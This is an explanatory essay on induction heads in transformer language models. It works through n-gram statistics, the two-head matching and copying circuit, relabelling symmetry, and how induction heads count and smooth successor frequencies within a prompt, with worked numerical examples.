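# Induction heads and n-gram statistics: how a copying rule works on text unlike the training data

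## What n-gram statistics are and what the induction rule claims

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text the model is reading. The model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If token A appeared earlier with token B right after it, and A now appears again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), a team at the AI company Anthropic, found these heads in very small models and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported them in models of up to about 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

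Both papers argued that these heads follow a general rule that works for any A and any B, so they don't need a stored record of which tokens usually follow which. If that is right, the heads should keep working on text that resembles nothing in the model's training data. The natural alternative is a model that predicts from such a record, so this section describes that model first.

### Predicting from counts

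A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text it trained on is its corpus. The simplest kind of language model does nothing except count the corpus, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use it to introduce the whole subject. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens: a bigram is a pair, a trigram a triple. To estimate how likely B is after A, a bigram model divides one count by another:

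P(B after A) = (number of times the corpus has A B) / (number of times it has A)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so "am" gets probability 2/3 after "I", and "do" gets the remaining 1/3. Every other word gets zero, including many plausible continuations such as "think" and "was".

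With more text, the counts start to reflect grammar and facts about the world. In 9,332 sentences that people put to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley, "want" follows 827 of the 2,533 occurrences of "i". The same table reflects grammar, since a verb usually comes after "to", and what people in Berkeley asked for, since Chinese food comes up more often than English food. Here, "n-gram statistics" means frequencies in the corpus, along with whatever grammar and world knowledge they encode.

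Longer n-grams give sharper predictions, but their counts quickly become sparse. Even the whole web is too small to give useful counts for entire sentences, because people keep writing new ones. A table of raw counts also has no way to handle a pair that didn't appear in the text used to build it.

### Where a transformer keeps its statistics

Most language models today are transformers, which contain no literal count table. They can still store the same information, and where they store it matters.

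A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position in the text then carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as that embedding. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks up to layer ℓ

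Here h(0) is the embedding. The MLP blocks process each position separately, while attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head has two separable sets of weights. The QK circuit determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from them. At the end, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, we can calculate how much each component added to a given token's logit, at least after setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

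Elhage and colleagues studied how adding layers changes what a transformer can express. With no layers, the embedding goes straight to the output, so the model's prediction depends only on the current token and can at best reproduce bigram statistics. Every larger transformer keeps this direct path, which often supplies pairs that no grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

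One layer of attention adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, stored associations of the form "B earlier in the text, A now, so predict C". For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. A one-layer model without MLPs is roughly a large look-up table of token pairs and skip-trigrams. Induction heads appear only with a second layer, because they depend on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position after it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a step from look-up tables towards something more like a computer program.

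### Could a head simply hold the table?

A quick calculation seems to favour the program. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is often used in this kind of research. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a stream 768 numbers wide, and 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head therefore works in 768 / 12 = 64 dimensions and has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) of 768 × 64 numbers each. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which describes retraining GPT-2 small from scratch, gives the whole model's size as 124,439,808 parameters.

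| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Possible trigrams (50,257³) | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Possible bigrams (50,257²) | about 2.5 billion |
| Parameters in all of GPT-2 small | about 124 million |
| Weights in one head (4 × 768 × 64) | 196,608 |

A full bigram table has nearly 13,000 cells for every weight in the head and about 20 for every parameter in the model. A full trigram table would be far too large for the model to store.

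The calculation doesn't rule out that the head uses a table, because most cells in the full table are empty and don't need to be stored. Jurafsky and Martin print an eight-by-eight sample of the Berkeley counts, and most of its entries are zero even though they chose words that go together. Engineers who build n-gram models also routinely prune rare entries and store each remaining probability in four to eight bits.

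Transformers also have their own compression method. Elhage and colleagues multiply out a single head's OV circuit over the whole vocabulary, which gives a matrix of about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of a token the head attends to and a token it might promote. The head therefore specifies a table of that size, but it generates the entries from its own few weights and the embeddings, which it shares with every other component and which add another 38.6 million numbers in GPT-2 small.

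This compression causes errors. A one-layer head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its weights store the two halves of the association separately. Elhage and colleagues saw mistakes like this often. Such a head still works as a table despite its mistakes, and GPT-2 small could spread a table across its 144 heads.

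The head has too few parameters to store 2.5 billion unrelated values exactly. It could still store a rough, compressed record of the common pairs, which would work well on much ordinary text. Parameter counts therefore can't show whether the head follows a copying rule or uses such a record. Telling them apart requires testing the head on pairs that a record of the corpus would not predict.

### The claim as its authors made it

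Elhage and colleagues compared induction heads with the heads in their one-layer models. Most of those heads also copied tokens, but only where the copied token could plausibly follow the current one, so they relied on stored statistics. An induction head instead looks at how the current token was last used in the text. It therefore "doesn't depend on learned statistics about whether one token can plausibly follow another", and a change in the kind of text should hurt it less. To test this, they fed a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the positions that the rule predicts. They said the head can cope with wildly different text as long as repeated sequences remain likely to recur.

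Olsson and colleagues write that induction heads "are not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics", and that the rule applies whatever A and B are. The heads can therefore "in some sense" work out of distribution, as long as the local statistics early in the text represent those that come later. In a footnote, they qualify this as a matter of degree. The heads "largely decouple A and B", but some may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

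The two conditions amount to roughly the same requirement, that earlier parts of a text predict later parts. Sometimes they don't, and Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They compared a model's predictions before and after the short stretch of training in which induction heads form. The model became far better at predicting the last of the four tokens that make up " The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the text. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of " Mrs Potter", because " Dursley" had followed " Mrs" both times before. They offer this as an illustration and not as systematic evidence, but it does show the rule working as described and giving the wrong answer.

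The two papers define "induction head" slightly differently. Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism that they traced through the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues define the head by its behaviour, since tracing weights in large models is much harder. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). They chose random sequences to exclude simpler heads that just attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next.

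*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, warns against treating the two definitions as interchangeable. A behavioural score does not reveal the mechanism inside a large model or what the head does on ordinary text. On ordinary text, the head may use much richer cues, and it may fall back on plain induction only when given random tokens, which lack those cues.

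Under the behavioural definition, "induction heads work on random tokens" is true by construction. The empirical finding is that models trained on ordinary text contain heads that pass the test. Determining what those heads rely on when useful corpus statistics are available is a separate, harder question.

### What "non-statistical" can mean

People sometimes summarise this by calling the induction rule "non-statistical", which could mean any of three separate claims. Only one of them is at issue here.

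The claim is that the head stores no corpus frequencies, so the boost it gives to B does not depend on how often B followed A in training. The claim covers only this head. The direct path, the MLPs and the other heads may still store many corpus statistics, and their outputs add to the same logits. Suppose a prompt mentions a Barack Lindqvist and repeats "Barack" some lines later. The direct path raises the logit for "Obama", the induction head raises the logit for "Lindqvist", and the model's prediction depends on the sum of all contributions. Proving that the head stores no corpus frequencies would therefore not show how much the model's prediction depends on statistics stored elsewhere.

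The head does seem to depend on counts within the prompt, which it can use without storing anything about the training corpus. Suppose A has occurred five times, four times before B and once before C. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the five matches will predict B more strongly than C. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that small transformers can learn a smoothed version of this counting, close to the methods that classical n-gram models use.

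The induction rule contains no frequency table, but a model still has to learn it in training, so the lack of a table doesn't mean the head would arise whatever the corpus was like. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained two-layer models on artificial sequences in which a few trigger tokens each had one fixed successor, chosen anew for each sequence. When the triggers were the same throughout training, the induction head responded only to those tokens, but when each sequence had its own random triggers, it responded to every repeated token. The corpus determined how general the rule became, even though memorising a trigger's successor would have been useless in both cases.

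### Two kinds of unfamiliar text

"Out of distribution" describes text that comes from a different source than the training data. The term covers a wide range of text, and two examples near opposite ends of that range behave quite differently.

The first example is a string of 100 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from GPT-2's vocabulary, followed by the same 100 tokens in the same order. Any given pair of neighbouring tokens had a one in 2.5 billion chance of coming up, and nobody has had reason to write most such pairs, so corpus statistics barely help predict the next token. The induction rule works well once the second copy has begun, because each token has already appeared with the correct next token after it.

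Suppose a short story is about a Mrs Quelvorne, an invented name. The model's vocabulary is unlikely to have a token for "Quelvorne", so the name is split into familiar pieces, in an order the corpus is unlikely to contain. Corpus statistics work well for the ordinary English around the name, and they even predict that some name will follow "Mrs", but they don't predict which piece of this name follows which. After the name has appeared once, the induction rule can predict that order.

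The random string is much clearer evidence of copying, because little else could produce the right answer. In the story, a model might guess the end of "Quelvorne" correctly by using the induction rule, stored knowledge of how English surnames tend to end, or both. However, the story is more like the text that models process in practice.

Both texts resemble the training corpus in that they repeat themselves, and the induction rule depends on this repetition to predict well. If the random string had no repeated passages and a token happened to occur twice, the chance that the same token followed it both times would be one in 50,257.

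## How two attention heads carry out the rule for any pair of tokens

Suppose a model reads the tokens D A B C A and has to predict the next one. The induction rule gives B, because B followed the earlier A. The embedding at B's position contains nothing about the A before it, so an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

### The two steps

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's embedding into the current position's residual stream. It writes this copy along different directions from the current token's embedding, so later components can read the two separately. The stream at B's position then carries both B and the token before it, A.

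The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final A, its QK circuit compares the current token with the predecessor stored at each position. The match is at B's position, so the head attends to B and not to the earlier A. Its OV circuit then reads B and raises B's logit. When nothing matches, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

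In symbols, let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and let P be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore positional information, other heads and layer normalisation, the stream at position j after the first layer is

x(j) = e(token j) + P e(token j−1)

The induction head at position i gives every position j up to i a score, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and adds up what it reads:

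score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

attention(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k ≤ i)

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of attention(i, j) × W_OV x(j)

Both x(i) and x(j) have two parts, so the score multiplies out into four terms. Two of them matter here:

- **Matching term:** e(token i)ᵀ W_QK P e(token j−1) compares the current token with the candidate's predecessor.
- **Plausibility term:** e(token i)ᵀ W_QK e(token j) compares the current token with the candidate itself.

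The induction rule uses the matching term, which Elhage and colleagues write as Id ⊗ A^(h−1) ⊗ W. Id means the current token enters the comparison from its own position. A^(h−1) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which has moved the other token forward by one position. W assigns a score to each pair of tokens. They call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head's output feeds into the keys, the vectors that a head compares with its current position.

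We can write W out as a table with a row and a column for every token, like the table for the OV circuit described earlier:

matching table = W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E

copying table = W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_E holds the embeddings and W_U converts the stream into logits. The plausibility term has its own table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. If an induction head stores statistics about particular tokens, they should appear as uneven entries in one of these three tables. The plausibility table is the most obvious place to store how often B follows A.

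### An example with numbers

Suppose a match scores 5, everything else scores 0, and the plausibility term is zero throughout. For the final A in D A B C A, the head computes the following:

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

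The attention on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or about 0.97. Suppose also that full attention to a token raises that token's logit by 10 and doesn't change the others. The head then adds about 9.7 to B's logit, 0.13 to A's (A occurs twice), and less than 0.1 each to C's and D's.

If J, Q, K and M replace D, A, B and C, the text reads J Q K M Q. The stored predecessors are none, J, Q, K and M. The current token, Q, matches the stored predecessor at position 3, where the score is 5, so K receives 0.97 of the attention and its logit rises by 9.7. The calculation is the same as before because it depends only on whether two tokens are equal. It would also be the same if A and B were "New" and "York", or "York" and "New".

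With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 would put only about 13% of the attention on the right token, so a head that works on long texts needs a larger gap between the scores of matches and those of other positions.

### Why no pair of tokens has its own entry

The example has relabelling symmetry, meaning that swapping token identities in the input swaps them in the prediction and changes nothing else. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this symmetry as a property of the task, since one mechanism can solve both "ab…a → b" and "uv…u → v".

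Every transformer has a weaker symmetry. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that relabelling the text leaves all the probabilities unchanged if we also reorder the model's embeddings and output weights to match. A bigram table has this property too, because we can swap "York" and "Jersey" in both the text and the table. The claim about induction heads is stronger because the weights stay fixed and only the text changes.

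That requirement restricts the tables severely. Suppose the matching table gives the same scores under every relabelling. Some relabelling turns the pair (A, A) into (B, B), or into any other pair of identical tokens, so all the entries on the diagonal must be equal. Some relabelling also turns (A, B) into any other pair of different tokens, so all the entries off the diagonal must be equal. The table therefore contains just two numbers, one for "same" and one for "different", and we can write it as

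matching table = β × identity + constant

The constant adds the same amount to the score of every position that has a predecessor. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the constant doesn't change how the head divides its attention among those positions. The same argument reduces the copying table to λ × identity plus a constant. This constant raises all logits equally, so it cancels in the final probabilities. In the example, β was 5 and λ was 10. No entry is specific to "New" and "York", so neither table could reflect how often that pair appeared in training.

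Conversely, if the matching and copying tables have this form, the plausibility term is flat, and the previous-token head goes by position alone, then the output depends only on which positions hold the same token. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) record this in a matrix with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. D A B C A and J Q K M Q give the same matrix.

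D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights of such a circuit by hand. In the first layer, they set the part of attention that depends on token content to zero, so each head attends a fixed distance back. In the second layer, the matching matrix consists of identity blocks, each multiplied by a single number. With several first-layer heads that attend different distances back, the circuit can match stretches of text longer than a single token.

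A transformer has to learn these identity matrices during training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a symbol that never appeared in training, even when the whole task is to output the input. Adding a trainable multiple of the identity to each head's OV matrix fixes this. Adding one to the QK product instead cut the training data needed for some reasoning tasks by about a factor of ten. Their copying result concerns new symbols, whereas the usual claim about induction heads concerns new pairs of familiar tokens, and the model could learn the identity for those tokens during training.

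Real embeddings also make the symmetry only approximate. If W_QK P acts as β times the identity on the residual stream, the score for tokens a and p is β times the dot product of e(a) and e(p). GPT-2 small has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and tokens with similar embeddings partly match each other.

### What a single layer can't do

Without the previous-token head, the matching term disappears, leaving only the plausibility term. The attention score from the current A to B then depends on the pair (A, B) and perhaps on the distance between them. In D A B C A, a one-layer head would give B the same score if the first A were replaced by another token.

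Relabelling symmetry also reduces such a head's single table of scores to "same" and "different", so the head can favour earlier copies of A or treat all tokens alike, but neither picks out B. To favour B, the head needs a specific entry for A and B. That entry and the copying table's entry for what B promotes together form a skip-trigram, the stored association described earlier.

One of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found resembles induction. GPT-style vocabularies often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". They can do this only because they have stored the connection between these three tokens. A two-layer circuit could predict "alph" after "R" without storing that connection, if that pair had appeared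 once earlier in the text.

### Do trained weights look like this?

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs to label an item after reading a list of item–label pairs. They multiplied out the weights into matrices whose rows and columns each stood for a token or a position. With a vocabulary of only 32 tokens, researchers can look at every entry in these matrices.

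In each layer, the strong entries of the resulting matrix were mostly in one block. In the first head, they ran just off the diagonal of the position block, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second head, they lay on the diagonal that compares the current token with the token the first head had retrieved. In the output layer, they lay on the diagonal that maps the token the second head retrieved to itself. Apart from some noise, these matrices match the circuit described above.

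They also proved why the diagonals appear, using a simplified model whose weights all start at zero. During training, these weights stay within a 19-dimensional space, however large the model is, and every block in that space is built from multiples of the identity and a fixed shift between positions. Only three of the 19 coordinates grew large in training, and those three make up an induction head. When the researchers trained only these three, the model learned in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

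The proof depends on drawing items and labels from a symmetric distribution, in which no direction, and so no token, is special. As a result, the weights have the same symmetry. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry, because "York" follows "New" far more often than most words do.

The 2026 paper by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues adds this complication by giving common tokens fixed partners. The 28-dimensional space of possible solutions for its two-layer model included a head that attends to the current token's usual partner, but learning concentrated on four directions. Three formed the usual induction head, and the fourth mapped the current token straight to its partner, effectively along the direct path. Ablations confirmed that the first three alone copied from context and the fourth alone gave the memorised answer. The model therefore stored the association outside the induction head. The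 theory assumes orthogonal embeddings and interchangeable partnerships, however, so it doesn't show that a large model trained on ordinary text separates copying from memorised associations as cleanly.

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained transformers on sequences of fresh random vectors instead of tokens, so the models had no associations to memorise. The models developed a previous-token head followed by an induction head. The researchers then froze the attention layers of one model and trained only new input and output embeddings for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, so its heads could work with inputs other than the vectors they had trained on.

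Gonon and colleagues also warn that the two-head wiring doesn't guarantee a general rule. If the tokens that can match come from a fixed set, a model may learn a circuit that works only for those tokens. The diagonal of the matching table would then have strong entries for some tokens and weak ones for the rest. The fixed trigger tokens in the experiments by Bietti and colleagues produced a specialised head of this kind. To support the general claim, researchers need to find the two heads and check the diagonal across the vocabulary.

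### Summary scores for larger models

The tables for a full vocabulary are too large to inspect, so researchers use summary scores. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the copying table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises that combination's logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, while a perfect copying table has only positive ones.

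In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the copying table and the matching table. Elhage and colleagues asked whether this evidence was circular, because they had first noticed these heads by their strong connection to the previous-token head. But a strong connection could have had either sign, so the positive eigenvalues were evidence for the proposed mechanism. The matching table's result is more informative because, by the same measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model also copied. Positive eigenvalues in the copying table therefore don't distinguish an induction head from a head that relies on stored plausibility.

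Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalue test has a weakness: a matrix can pass by "copying on average" and still fail for some tokens. A vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y, is enough to show this:

| | Change in logit of X | Change in logit of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Head attends to X | −1 | +2 |
| Head attends to Y | −3 | +4 |

The eigenvalues of this table, 1 and 2, are both positive, yet the head promotes Y whichever token it attends to. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so Y's large entry makes up for X's negative one. Elhage and colleagues also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but they weren't sure that any of these measures fully captured copying.

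They later corrected one of their diagrams after finding a bug in the code that measured how strongly the heads connect. The induction heads were still linked to the previous-token head, but two of them also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Some induction heads therefore use more than the minimal circuit, even in a two-layer model.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, introduced scores that look directly at the connection between the two heads. They multiplied the induction head's QK matrix by the previous-token head's OV matrix, which gives the product W_QK P from the matching term. Their diagonal score is

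z = (mean of the diagonal entries − mean of all entries) / standard deviation of all entries

The first score measures how closely the product resembles a multiple of the identity plus noise. Pure noise scores close to 0. An exact multiple of the identity scores √(d − 1) in d dimensions, or about 7.9 for the trained 64-dimensional model. The second score, subspace matching, takes the 10 main directions along which the first head writes and the 10 main directions from which the second head reads, and finds the closest alignment between the two sets. A score of 1 means that the sets share a direction.

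Song and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy repeated segments. Both scores jumped around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy correctly on unfamiliar sequences. They also calculated a token matching ratio, the share of tokens whose strongest match is the token itself. This ratio comes closer than the two scores to testing the rule for any token, because a few very strong matches can't make up for many failures.

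Song and colleagues found the same structure in pretrained models, including GPT-2 and several models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Shuffling the QK matrices among a model's induction heads only slightly reduced its ability to continue a repeated random sequence. Replacing those matrices with ones from randomly chosen other heads reduced it much more. The induction heads therefore seem to read from a shared part of the residual stream. In GPT-2, they estimated that this part has 50 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Removing those dimensions from the attention calculation in a quarter of all heads greatly reduced copying accuracy, whereas keeping only those dimensions reduced it little.

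These interventions are stronger evidence than the scores because they show that the model uses the connection. But neither the eigenvalue test nor the set of scores from Song and colleagues measures the plausibility term. An induction head with a nearly perfect matching table would pass all of these tests even if it also attended a little more to tokens that often follow the current one in the corpus, and so contained some n-gram statistics.

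### Is this variable binding?

In a computer program, a variable is a named slot that can hold any value, and an instruction such as "print x" works the same way whatever x contains. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued about whether neural networks can do anything similar. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, suggest that the induction circuit comes close. They say the previous-token head writes into a particular subspace of the stream that works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program". This head stores the preceding token as the variable's value, and the induction head retrieves it later. They regard this separation between storing a value and using it as crucial to computing with variables.

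They also describe the circuit as a "non-content-specific" computation, one that follows the same procedure whatever its content. Relabelling symmetry makes this idea precise, and the comparison with variables holds only as far as the symmetry does. If the circuit stored and matched common words but failed on rare ones, it would be like a variable that could hold only certain values.

The induction head must also use what the slot contains. We could test this by changing the predecessor stored at B's position in D A B C A from A to D. The head should then no longer attend to B when the final token is A, but should do so when it is D. This test would meet a standard Millière and Buckner adopt for saying that a network represents something, which requires the activity to carry the information, affect behaviour in a relevant way and be capable of being wrong. Song and colleagues removed the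 shared dimensions and showed that copying depends on them, but this doesn't show that the prediction follows a false value placed there.

Part of Millière and Buckner's account is hard to reconcile with the comparison. They say an induction head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one, so after "the cat sat on the mat. The dog" it could predict "sat" again. Under relabelling symmetry, "cat" and "dog" are different tokens and don't match. A head that treats them as similar uses something the model learned from its corpus. The head needn't have stored that "sat" often follows "dog", so it could still lack n-gram statistics, but its computation would depend on content.

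A classical computer looks up a variable by following an address to one location and reading one value, whereas an induction head compares the current token with every position at once and returns a weighted mixture. This further difference may be why they call the circuit only "somewhat analogous" to variable lookup. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, which does arithmetic on positions and so is closer to following an address. This works only in models that keep position information in the residual stream.

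Later work found clearer cases of variable binding in transformers. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a model that learned to look up the values of variables in short programs, using its residual stream as an addressable memory. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables that earlier layers compute. These are different heads from the standard induction heads, which work on direct representations of the tokens. If the variable-binding reading is right, an ordinary induction head's variable holds a particular token rather than an abstract role that many tokens could fill.

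## What the rule counts inside the prompt

In a prompt of ordinary text, a word like "the" may appear forty times, followed by thirty different words. An induction head then divides its attention among many matches, and its output is a weighted tally of the tokens that followed them. So even a head that stores nothing about the training corpus estimates which tokens are likely to come next, using the prompt as its sample.

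### Counting successors

The strict version of this estimate appears in Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. For pairs of tokens it is

P(m after A) = (times m followed A earlier in the prompt) / (times any token followed A earlier in the prompt)

This is the bigram formula that Jurafsky and Martin apply to a corpus, with the prompt in place of the corpus.

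In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) designed a task that a model can solve with these counts alone. They generated each training sequence with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one, according to a table of transition probabilities. They drew a new table for every sequence, usually for a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Averaged over all the tables, every token is equally likely to follow every other, so bigram statistics from the whole corpus are useless, and the model has to estimate the current table from the prompt.

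Edelman and colleagues give an example with three tokens. With the letters X, Y and Z in place of their numbers, it reads:

Y X Y Y Z X Z Y Y X Y Y Y Y Z

Nine of the 15 tokens are Y, so a guess from overall frequency would be Y. But the current token is Z, and the two earlier Zs preceded an X and a Y. Strict counting gives each of those a probability of 1/2. Two observations are weak evidence, though, and the best estimate is close to

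(times m followed A + 1) / (times any token followed A + vocabulary size)

which gives 2/5 to X, 2/5 to Y and 1/5 to Z. The extra 1 in the numerator reflects how the researchers drew the tables, with all transition probabilities equally likely beforehand.

Two-layer transformers without MLPs came close to the best possible loss on this task, but one-layer transformers did not. In the trained two-layer models, the last token attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of it. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), such a prediction needs only the successor counts from the sequence, and the two-head circuit can compute them.

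*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and did not explore changes in the distribution of chains. The second objection seems too strong, since Edelman's group also trained a model only on chains in which every token is equally common in the long run, and it still predicted well on the full range of chains. The first objection matters more, because a model that keeps seeing the same few chains can memorise them.

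The head's output also differs from a set of frequencies. Attention weights are proportions, but a transformer adds the result to its logits, which the softmax then exponentiates. Suppose B gets 2/3 of the attention and C gets 1/3, and full attention raises a logit by 10, as in the earlier example. The two logits then differ by 3.3, so the odds of B against C are about 28 to 1, although the ratio of their counts is 2 to 1. Edelman and colleagues note that a suitable linear rescaling gets close to the best loss in their task, but their vocabulary was tiny. In a large model, the head gives larger boosts to tokens with higher counts, but the final probabilities also depend on the size of the boosts and on every other component.

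### Smoothing the counts

Strict counting gives zero probability to any successor that hasn't appeared yet, and it trusts a single observation completely. Classical n-gram models fix this by smoothing, which moves some probability to other tokens. D'Angelo and colleagues show that an induction head smooths its counts whenever its attention is less than perfectly sharp. When the head matches only one token of context, their estimator is

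P(m) = (S/V + w × matched(m) + unmatched(m)) / (S + w × matched + unmatched)

- **matched(m)** is the number of positions that hold m directly after an earlier A.
- **unmatched(m)** is the number of other positions that hold m.
- **matched** and **unmatched** are the same counts for all tokens together.
- **w** is how much more attention a match gets than a non-match. It equals e^β, where β is the gap between their scores.
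- **S** is the weight of the start-of-sequence token, if there is one, and V is the vocabulary size.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens and the text D A B E D A B E D A C E D A. The first D has no predecessor, so the estimator leaves it out. Among the other 13 positions, B follows A twice, C follows A once, and ten positions hold neither B nor C. Let a match weigh 20 times as much as a non-match:

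| Next token | Matched | Unmatched | Strict counting | Smoothed, S = 0 | Smoothed, S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 60/170 = 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 20/70 = 0.29 | 40/170 = 0.24 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/70 = 0.06 | 24/170 = 0.14 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/70 = 0.04 | 23/170 = 0.14 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/70 = 0.04 | 23/170 = 0.14 |

Without a start token, the smoothed estimate blends how often m followed A with how often m occurred at all. Here the first gets 57/70 of the weight and the second gets 13/70. If A had more matches, the first would get a larger share, and if A had none, the prediction would use only overall frequency. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard method from the n-gram era, makes a similar blend with weights that stay the same for every text.

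The start token, by contrast, gives every token the same pseudo-count, an imaginary observation added to the real ones. With S = 100 and five tokens, each token gets 20, as much as one extra match would add. If the head ignored non-matches completely and kept this ratio, it would follow the add-one formula from the Markov-chain task exactly, and B's probability would be (2 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 0.375.

The best sharpness for the head depends on the length of the text, because non-matches accumulate. D'Angelo and colleagues approximate the best w as 1 + (T − 2)/5 for a text of T tokens, using chains like those of Edelman and colleagues but with five possible tokens and no start token. By this formula, a weight of 20 suits a text of 97 tokens, but 3.4 would be better for the 14-token example.

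D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers on chains in which the next token depends on the previous two. Without a start token, the models spread attention over partial matches and made nearly optimal predictions, while strict counting did badly on short sequences. With a start token, the models relied on pseudo-counts. In a harder version of the task, pairs that shared their more recent token tended to have similar successors. The models then used partial matches even with a start token, gave more weight to agreement on the more recent token, and did better than any fixed pseudo-count. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers did as well as the trained models, which included a standard transformer with MLPs. All the sequences were artificial, and D'Angelo and colleagues leave large models and natural text to future work.

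This smoothing needs no corpus statistics. Every term depends only on which positions hold the same token, so the estimator keeps relabelling symmetry. However, the pseudo-counts are equal only because D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the start token's embedding to be neutral. In a language model, training could in principle make attention to the start token favour words that are common in general. That would add corpus frequencies of single tokens to the head's output, but no record of which token follows A. Even if the head writes almost nothing when it attends to the start token, as in the model of Elhage and colleagues, the start token still draws attention away from the matches. This reduces their boosts and so also makes the prediction more cautious.

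### When the earlier text misleads

Suppose p(m) is the share of earlier A's that preceded m, and q(m) is the probability of m after A in the rest of the text. If a model predicts p, its average loss on those later tokens is

−(sum over m of q(m) log p(m)) = H(q) + KL(q, p)

H(q), the entropy of q, is randomness that no predictor can remove. KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. The corpus doesn't appear in this formula. If r(m) is the corpus frequency of m after A, a bigram table has an average loss of H(q) + KL(q, r). Copying therefore has a lower average loss than the table when KL(q, p) is smaller than KL(q, r), which means that the earlier part of the prompt predicts the later part better than the corpus does.

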